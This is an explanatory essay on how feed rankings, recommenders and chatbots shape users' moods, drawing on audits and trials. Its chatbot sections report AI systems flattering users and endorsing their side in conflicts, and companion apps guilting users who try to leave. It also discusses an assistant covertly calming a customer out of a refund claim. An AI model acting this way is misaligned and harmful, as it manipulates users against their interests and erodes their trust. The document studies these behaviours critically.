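Replies can explain this but likes can't, because people mostly liked posts they agreed with and often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the For You feed resembled the posts people had replied to. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". Epstein was more careful in speaking to 404 Media, and said only that there seemed to be some evidence that X's software learned more from replies. His caution is reasonable, since the study was observational and the researchers were inferring the weights from outside X.

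Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, then largely confirmed the mechanism. In a post that 404 Media added to its story on 18 August 2026, he wrote that the software's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. He said this was "no longer true", and that the previous month X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

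This change would work in the invented example. If the otter clip came from a friend, its reply term would rise from 0.05 to 0.75 and its score from 0.35 to 1.05, above the insult's 0.62. But angry replies would still lead the software to show more. If the man with the smartwatch has just argued with a friend who is now posting about it, the new weight makes things worse for him. Bier gave no data with his claim, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Still, the audit describes X in autumn 2024, so a designer shouldn't assume the feed works the same way now.

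A more basic limit here is that the audit measured clashes of values rather than mood. Someone who cares about nature may calmly read a post in favour of a new motorway. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the measurements when it says that feeds steer people toward outrage-inducing content, though Bier's account suggests that on X, posts that clashed with users' values often provoked outrage too.

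### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Experiments that change people's feeds give better evidence about cause. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment used a browser extension, so it did not need X's cooperation. When a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which flagged those that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved the flagged posts down for some people and up for others.

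The regression tables in the 2024 version of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* show that, while using the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 4.65 points lower and their sadness 3.28 points lower than a comparison group did. They also rated themselves 2.56 points calmer, but that difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from −0.47 to 5.60. The Decoder reports that people who saw more hostile posts felt more anger and sadness, and that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

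These figures are in points, but to compare them with other studies we need standard deviations. We can convert them roughly if we assume that half the participants were in the experiment with fewer hostile posts, and that the researchers split them evenly between the altered and ordinary feeds. The width of the confidence interval then implies that anger ratings had a standard deviation of about 16.6 points. On those assumptions, the effect was about 0.28 standard deviations for anger and, by the same reasoning, 0.19 for sadness.

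The 2024 experiment and the 2023 audit found effects on anger of roughly the same size, although the experiment changed the feed for ten days and the audit used questions about single tweets. Taking away what makes people angry reduced their anger but didn't clearly make them calm, which also matters to anyone designing a calming feed. People may have needed something pleasant in its place.

### Six months of kinder feeds

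The longest test of alternative rankings so far came from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed ways to make feeds better for society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from September 2024 to February 2025, again run through a browser extension. The 9,386 American participants used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, made up of three of the winning designs and two simpler ones. All of them gave informed consent, unlike the users in Facebook's emotion experiment, which the section on consent covers.

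The five designs worked as follows:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that break stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
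- The last added news on topics the user already followed, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

On average, the five designs reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. They slightly worsened people's recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index.

Most of that deterioration came from the added news (−0.068) and the stereotype-breaking posts (−0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news makes people feel bad, that posts that contradict people's preconceptions are unpleasant, and that the new material displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The design that promoted compassion and demoted outrage did not produce a significant decline. A feed can apparently be better for democracy and less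 pleasant to use, so a company that wants to calm its users can't assume that a ranking designed to reduce political hostility will do that.

The trial found no effect on well-being, although moving hostile posts down had reduced anger within ten days in the other study. This may be partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their social media use on phones. A person might have seen compassionate posts on a computer but the usual fights on a phone. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and anger while scrolling can fall without any change in how someone's life is going. The trial also lost many participants. Some 17,095 people installed the extension, and the final survey had 3,739 responses, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

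### Switching off the ranking, or the whole app

Some researchers have replaced ranked feeds with posts in chronological order. In the best-known study, published in 2023, academics worked with Meta to test this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Political attitudes are a poor stand-in for mood, though the 2023 study is often cited as evidence that ranking does little harm.

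Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 that included a question about life satisfaction. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and lowered well-being by 0.033. Among those who had used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered well-being by 0.010. Neither change in well-being was statistically significant.

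These null results do not rule out a small harm from switching the ranking on. The published significance levels imply a 95% interval for its effect on well-being that runs from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.03. The group that switched the ranking off was three times as large, and its interval excludes a benefit of more than about 0.03. So a user who turns off X's ranking should not expect to feel noticeably more satisfied with life seven weeks later.

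Switching the ranking off doesn't undo all its effects, though. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. If a ranking can lead people to follow accounts that change their politics, it can presumably also lead them to follow accounts that make them angry, and they would still see those posts in a chronological feed.

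*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised trials, run before the 2020 election, that took away the whole platform. Some people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the comparison groups deactivated for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group and by 0.041 in the six-week Instagram group.

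The American libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected to the attention these figures received and pointed out that the Instagram result is not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Researchers need this correction because testing several outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance. The objection is fair, and it leaves the Facebook result as the firmer of the two. In exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. These findings are suggestions to test in the next trial, since the researchers had many possible subgroups to look at.

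Deactivation also removes much more than the feed's ranking. A person who leaves Facebook loses the arguments, but also the birthday photos and the local choir's rehearsal times, and may spend the time on another app. A small average benefit from leaving is therefore weak evidence of how much a better ranking could help people who stay.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

The table puts the main estimates side by side. A positive number means more of whatever the third column names.

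| Study | What changed | What people reported | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets instead of the latest ones | Anger on reading a tweet | +0.27 |
| Milli and colleagues | The same | Anxiety, sadness and happiness on reading a tweet | +0.12, +0.09 and +0.12 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts for ten days | Anger while using the feed | About −0.28 (rough conversion) |
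| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook for six weeks instead of one | Better emotional state | +0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Instagram for six weeks instead of one | Better emotional state | +0.041, not significant after correction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on for seven weeks | Well-being | −0.033, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings for up to six months | Good experiences on social media | −0.038 |

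The effects on anger during use are at least four times as large as the effects on people's general state, partly because the units differ. In the Twitter audit, one standard deviation is the spread of reactions to tweets, while in the deactivation trials it is the spread of emotional health across a population that includes people with severe depression. A tweet can therefore be much more annoying than the average tweet without having a comparably large effect on a person's emotional health.

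Dilution probably explains the rest of the gap between the large short-term effect and the tiny long-term one. Someone who uses a platform for half an hour a day is also affected by work, family and the weather during their other waking hours, and anger at a stranger's post may fade in minutes. The two findings are therefore compatible.

For a calming app, a feed's short-term effect on mood matters more than its size in the long-run studies suggests. Arousal left over from one experience can intensify the reaction to the next (excitation transfer), so ten bad minutes can matter a good deal just before a difficult phone call. None of these experiments measured what people did in the minutes after they closed the feed.

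Averages can also hide people who are badly affected. If giving up Facebook improved the emotional state of one person in twenty by 1.2 standard deviations and did nothing for the other nineteen, the average improvement would be 0.06, as the trial found. It would also be 0.06 if everyone improved by that trivial amount. A company with hundreds of millions of users should want to know which is closer to the truth, and it can't learn that from the overall average.

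### Whether angrier users stay longer

In the toy model, calming the user reduced the platform's watch time. The field evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Stray and colleagues cite a separate field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. These results would be expected if platforms have already tuned their rankings for engagement, since almost any change would then reduce it.

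But in the six-month trial, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12 seconds, and increased use of X by 19 seconds. These changes were small, though the increase on X was statistically significant. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could improve their effects on society without losing business.

The two experiments seem to conflict over X, but they used different rankings, so their results may be compatible. Another possibility is that hostile posts keep people scrolling today but wear them out over several months. A longer planning horizon would then favour calmer feeds, the opposite of the toy model's result. Neither experiment can settle this, because nobody randomly assigned people to versions of the same ranking with short and long planning horizons.

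X's ranking seems to have produced anger as a side effect of counting replies, and Bier says the company changed the weights once it noticed. This counts against the simple explanation that companies produce misery because they profit from it. An unintended effect can do as much harm as a planned one, but it may be easier to remove.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If replies are a poor guide to what people want, a feed could use their stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this with tweets they had already collected. From the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person had most wanted to see. This selection made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did.

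One drawback was that the new selection contained fewer partisan tweets mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own party, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

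This was a small simulation. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, so the pool may have contained few polite posts from political opponents. The simulation also chose each person's tweets from ones they had already rated, whereas a real feed has to predict what someone will want before they see it.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked users a more general question, how much weight a feed should give to each of several values, and ranked posts to match. The advantage is that users answer once instead of rating every post. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

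However, a feed that reflects a user's values can still upset him. A user who cares deeply about justice may ask for a feed full of injustice and read it with a racing pulse. He has good reason to want that feed, and an app that replaced it with calmer content would override his choice. A calming app should ask about mood separately, as Deezer does with its mood wheel, and let him choose when to set the news aside.

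### Entertainment feeds and the value of personalisation

Personalised ranking also helps people find things they enjoy. The clearest figures come from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of what two million users chose from about 7,000 films and series, and used it to estimate how much less people would watch under simpler systems.

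- With the kind of recommender that Netflix used ten years earlier, engagement would fall by 4%.
- With a list of the most popular titles, the same for everyone, it would fall by 12%.
- With random recommendations, it would fall by 16%.

The first two alternatives would also narrow the range of titles people watch. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix changed how often it recommended different kinds of title. The model's predictions about what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results. But the percentages come from the model, since nobody gave viewers random recommendations. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

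Netflix's recommender seems to influence viewing mostly by helping people find things that suit them, and much less by simply making titles prominent. Zielnicki and colleagues examined why a user to whom Netflix recommends a title is more likely to watch it than an average user to whom it doesn't. They attributed about 51% of the difference to the first user's existing tastes, 42% to recommendations having more effect on the people Netflix aims them at, and only 7% to the general effect of putting a title in front of someone.

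These percentages measure viewing, just as the score on X measured replies and likes, so they don't show that viewers are better off by a similar amount. The researchers argue that engagement and variety are associated with long-term satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions. But they rightly decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users, since an extra hour of a thriller might be the best part of someone's evening or might leave him short of sleep.

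Entertainment feeds still seem less likely than political ones to make people angry. The mechanism that Bier described depends on angry replies, which a nature documentary on Netflix doesn't get. The 2023 audit also supports this, because anger rose more among political tweets than among tweets in general.

Gauthier and colleagues found that entertainment accounts supplied 42% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 52% of those in its ranked feed, while the share from news outlets was 27% in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. A ranking can promote both angry activists and comedians, and the effect on a particular user's mood will depend on which of them he responds to.

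Entertainment also has risks. In the film-choice experiments in the first section, people preferred unpleasant, high-arousal films whatever their mood, so a recommender that learns from choices may learn to offer tense people films about murder. Short-video apps combine this kind of recommender with an endless feed and a comment box. People who want ten minutes of relief are most likely to look there, but none of the ranking experiments above altered the feed of an app like TikTok.

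## Chatbots and AI-generated media that change how users feel

A recommender system can only send existing clips to the man with the smartwatch, whereas a chatbot can write a reply for him within seconds. He may well tell the chatbot what the argument was about, which the media app could not detect from his pulse, so the chatbot can fit its reply to his circumstances much better. It can also take his side, which may soothe him while making him less likely to apologise.

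Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. If upset users give good ratings to replies that take their side, training makes such replies more common in other people's conversations too. Outsiders have trouble noticing this because usually only the user sees the reply, whereas anyone can watch the clips in a catalogue.

### How approval ratings produce flattery

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, software scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals. Some come from raters who pick the better of two replies, and others can come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

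Ratings work well when people can judge an answer immediately, for example by running code, but less well for personal advice, because people like to hear that they are right. Suppose a man asks for advice after an argument, and the model could give either of two replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Main score | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Says he was right and should not back down | 0.5 | 80% |
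| Sympathises, then asks how the other person might see it | 0.6 | 60% |

If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total is:

total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

When the weight on ratings, w, is 0.2, the second reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56. At w = 0.5, the first scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The ranking switches at w = 1/3, so a developer who raises the weight on ratings can end up with a flattering chatbot without deciding to build one.

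OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. It also fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

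Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those results, finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

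The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on approval, and the model's responses were geared toward winning approval. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but provisional. The company describes no test that removed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

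In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one the researchers had made less agreeable. Those who used the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers reported that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

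Participants reported these intentions straight after one chat, and some may have apologised later anyway. But the result suggests that user ratings are a poor way to judge a calming chatbot. In related experiments with invented conflicts, neither a cooler tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect. So labelling a chatbot as a machine does little to protect an angry user from the effects of being told he is right.

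### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they gain when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave.

GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving, such as saying that the user was leaving too soon, that the companion would suffer without them, or that it had something else to tell them. They found such attempts in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none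 on the sixth app, Flourish, a well-being companion run by a public benefit corporation.

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Both figures cover only conversations in which the user says goodbye, and most people leave without doing so. In data from three other sources, between 11.5% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell. If companion users behave similarly, these tactics would appear in very roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most involved users probably meet the tactics most often.

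The audit can't show whether the companies intended this behavior. Several of the apps let users talk to popular characters, and a character written as a possessive vampire may refuse to let go of a user's arm because that fits the role. But the audit found no such behavior in Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, told them to say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. People who got a polite goodbye stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm kept people for 63 seconds.

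The multiples are large mainly because hardly anyone stays after a polite goodbye. The extra time was less than a minute and a half, and participants were leaving because the researchers told them to. More worryingly, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A platform that counted those messages as engagement would be including people's attempts to leave.

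Some companion chatbots try to prolong a conversation long before the user says goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a man describes telling his companion that he felt a bit down. Its reply made him feel better, and it then asked him to say more about how he was feeling. A system meant to calm him could have stopped after the first reply, because he already felt better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may prolong conversations, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

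### Loneliness and dependence after weeks of use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials of the longer-term effects of chatbot use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

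People who used the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum, and someone having a lonely month may chat more. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

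The randomised comparisons are better evidence, and they showed small differences. Voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and somewhat less dependent. The researchers adjusted these figures for time spent chatting, which can distort the comparison because the voices themselves led people to chat for longer.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial. The researchers altered an open model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, in five steps from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version for a short chat every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

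Warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth chat because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Warm versions also improved people's mood right after a chat by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit faded too. After a month, the difference between their effects on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but a very small benefit or harm, at least for five to ten minutes of chatting a day.

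Attachment, by contrast, grew. People who had used the warm versions were sadder by 6 points out of 100 when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek an AI companion in future. The warmest versions put people off, and moderately warm ones produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while missing it more. If each trend were equally likely to go up or down by chance, 25% would show this pattern, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also discussed emotional topics.

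Talking about feelings did not help in either trial. In the British one, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). In the American one, people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. Personal topics were associated with less dependence in the American trial, while emotional topics were associated with more reliance in the British one. The trials used different questions and comparison topics, so these results may not actually conflict.

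Both trials recruited from the general public, while *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier and more personal use was associated with lower well-being, and people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. These links were weak. The part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that ran through time with other people was about 0.02 standard deviations. Because the study measured time with others, well-being and later chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, it can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people without company turned to chatbots.

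### Evidence that chatbots can help

Chatbots that deliver a recognised therapy have better results, at least for depression. Most of the trials concern cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 people and found that the chatbots reduced depressive symptoms, with an effect size of d = 0.40. The average user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. The studies varied widely, so a particular chatbot may do much better or worse.

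For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 people showed almost no effect (d = 0.03), and the confidence interval excluded a benefit larger than about 0.15. Results on anxiety matter more for a calming app than results on depression, because anxiety is closer to stress and feeling threatened.

The comparison group matters here, as it did with nature videos. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial in which students used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about d = 0.44 relative to students who only received information, but the information group may have expected less help. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and questionnaires alone. This design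 is more informative because it can separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to, though with 185 people in three groups, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

AI companions can also relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it cites, texting daily with another participant, assigned at random, helped more than texting with a companion, although the human pairs had also met briefly. A chatbot may therefore be a good choice for someone who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, but not for someone who could ring a friend.

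Participants in these trials had agreed to take part. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression joined a six-week trial and knew whether they had received the app or a digital workbook. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper to the MIT trial, reports ethics approval, explicit informed consent and a $100 payment. Participants in the British trial also gave informed consent, and the researchers monitored their welfare.

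The therapy results therefore apply to people who wanted help with a problem they had recognised. People have to practise CBT themselves, so these results are weak evidence for an app that detects a bad mood and starts treating it without being asked. Someone who discovers that a friendly chat was secretly an intervention may also stop trusting the chatbot.

### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both offering feeds of short AI-generated videos. No published randomised trial seems to have tested how such a feed affects mood, so the best available evidence is about ordinary clips and chatbots.

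That evidence suggests that AI-generated clips could either calm users or keep them awake. A generator could make a tired user a quiet clip about something he finds restful, with no insults or shouting couples. But an ordinary feed can only choose among existing clips, while a generator rewarded for watch time could keep making variations until one was more gripping than any of them. The supply never runs out, so lost sleep is at least as much of a risk as with ordinary short videos. The British chatbot trial also suggests that viewers' reactions in the first week would poorly predict their reactions in the fourth.

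### Developers' rules on flattery and dependence

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The rule made little difference because OpenAI did not test before release whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B test results look good.

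Later versions of the Model Spec also discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows emotional support but tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. It also asks Claude to care whether a person has other sources of support. These rules are sensible, but the companies wrote them themselves. Separate laws now cover some companion services.

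Checking compliance is difficult because the same words can comfort one person and hook another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for software that looks for uncalled-for attempts to prolong a conversation or bring the user back, such as cliffhangers, making the user feel guilty for being away, and phrases like "I'm always here for you". A frightened person might badly need to hear that last phrase. The instructions make an exception for users who explicitly ask for a companion, but people in distress don't always say so clearly what they want.

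### Training for long-term well-being

A more ambitious idea is to change what developers train models to do. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

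Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who may not be interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer once, and a rater would probably approve of it. Repeated for weeks, it helps the user avoid an unpleasant truth, but raters who judge each reply separately would not mark it down for that.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train a model to take account of this, in order of increasing cost:

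- The developer could score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing everything the user believes.
- A second model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and those predictions could serve as rewards.
- Users could report days or weeks later whether they regretted what they did, and training could favour the conversations that ended well.

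The third option is the most direct, but the outcome comes late and has many other causes. If someone's relationship improves in March, a developer will find it hard to know which reply in February helped. Differences between versions may also be very small. To detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the effect that emotional topics had in the British trial, a developer would need roughly 4,400 people per version, or fewer after adjusting for how they felt beforehand.

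Follow-up surveys also collect intimate information, and somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues answer that the surveys should be voluntary and minimal, and that current training already shapes people's lives through measures that nobody audits. This answers the charge of paternalism well, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. A harder problem is that the people most attached to a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to choose a coach. A model trained on later reports could also learn to make people feel pleased with their decisions, whether or not they were good.

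Some critics would add features such as break reminders instead of changing how the model is trained. Anderson and colleagues respond that these features would constantly work against a model trained to please. That seems right for flattery, which is part of the replies themselves, but a companion chatbot's manipulative farewells might be much easier to fix separately.

### Jokes for a furious customer

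Suppose a man is furious that an airline cancelled his flight and refused a refund, and he asks an AI assistant for help with a complaint. The assistant jokes about airline food to calm him down, but doesn't tell him that this is why it is joking.

The jokes may not work. In the older mood experiments, people in a bad mood avoided comedy. Jokes about airlines are also very close to what upset him, so he may reasonably feel that the assistant isn't taking him seriously.

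If the jokes work, the customer may lose money. Suppose 100 customers each have a valid claim for £200, and 70 would pursue it while angry but only 50 would after the jokes. The jokes have cost the customers £4,000 in total, yet an assistant judged on mood alone would be rated a success. If the airline runs the assistant, it has kept that £4,000, so it should not decide how angry its customers ought to be. Whether the hidden purpose also makes the jokes manipulative depends on one's account of manipulation.

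Joining in his anger could be just as bad. An assistant trained on approval might tell him that the airline is run by crooks and that he should say so to the woman at the desk, even though she didn't cancel the flight. But the experiments on sycophancy were about conflicts between people. If the airline owes him a refund, it is in the wrong, and the assistant can agree with him once it has checked the facts.

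A better reply would say briefly that his anger is understandable, draft the claim, and offer him something funny while he waits on hold. He could turn down the comedy and still get the claim. If he had asked the assistant last month to make him laugh whenever he starts ranting, it could open with a joke, but it should still draft the claim. The case for calming him first is stronger if he is about to send the airline a threat, because that could hurt him much more than losing the refund.

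## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

An assistant that jokes with a furious airline customer to calm him down hides its purpose. So does a friend who takes someone to lunch to cheer him up, and few people would object to that. Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to explain what separates manipulation from acceptable influence, but they disagree about whether an app manipulates the man with the smartwatch when it sends him comedy and animal clips after an argument without telling him why.

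Manipulation usually means influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person. It differs from persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people commonly use the word to express disapproval, but it also raises the question of whether manipulation is always immoral. This question matters for calming content because someone could agree that an app manipulates its users and still think it should do so.

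### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The victim may lose money, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the deeper harm is to the victim's autonomy, roughly the ability to act for one's own reasons.

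In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a Twitter user knows that the feed favours posts that provoke her, but she still comes away full of resentment. The companion chatbots' pleas for users not to leave are also open attempts to keep them there.

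Klenk adds that if manipulation must by definition be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether a company had manipulated someone would then depend partly on how alert that person was. Regulators might also conclude that they should educate the public instead of restraining companies.

A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that the daughter knows what her father is doing, so the decision is still hers, however bad she feels. This reply is less convincing in the case of the Twitter feed. The user knows roughly how the ranking works, but not why she saw a particular post on an evening when she was already upset, so much of the influence may be hidden from her.

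### Influence that bypasses reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts less weight on secrecy. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". This makes manipulation a matter of degree, ranging from subliminal advertising, which bypasses reflection completely, to a road sign warning of deer, which doesn't bypass it at all.

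Many cases fall between manipulation and acceptable influence. Suppose a health campaign warns people that ignoring its advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but the campaign has picked the wording most likely to frighten people. Sunstein thinks this can count as mild manipulation, but that it might still be justified if it saves enough lives.

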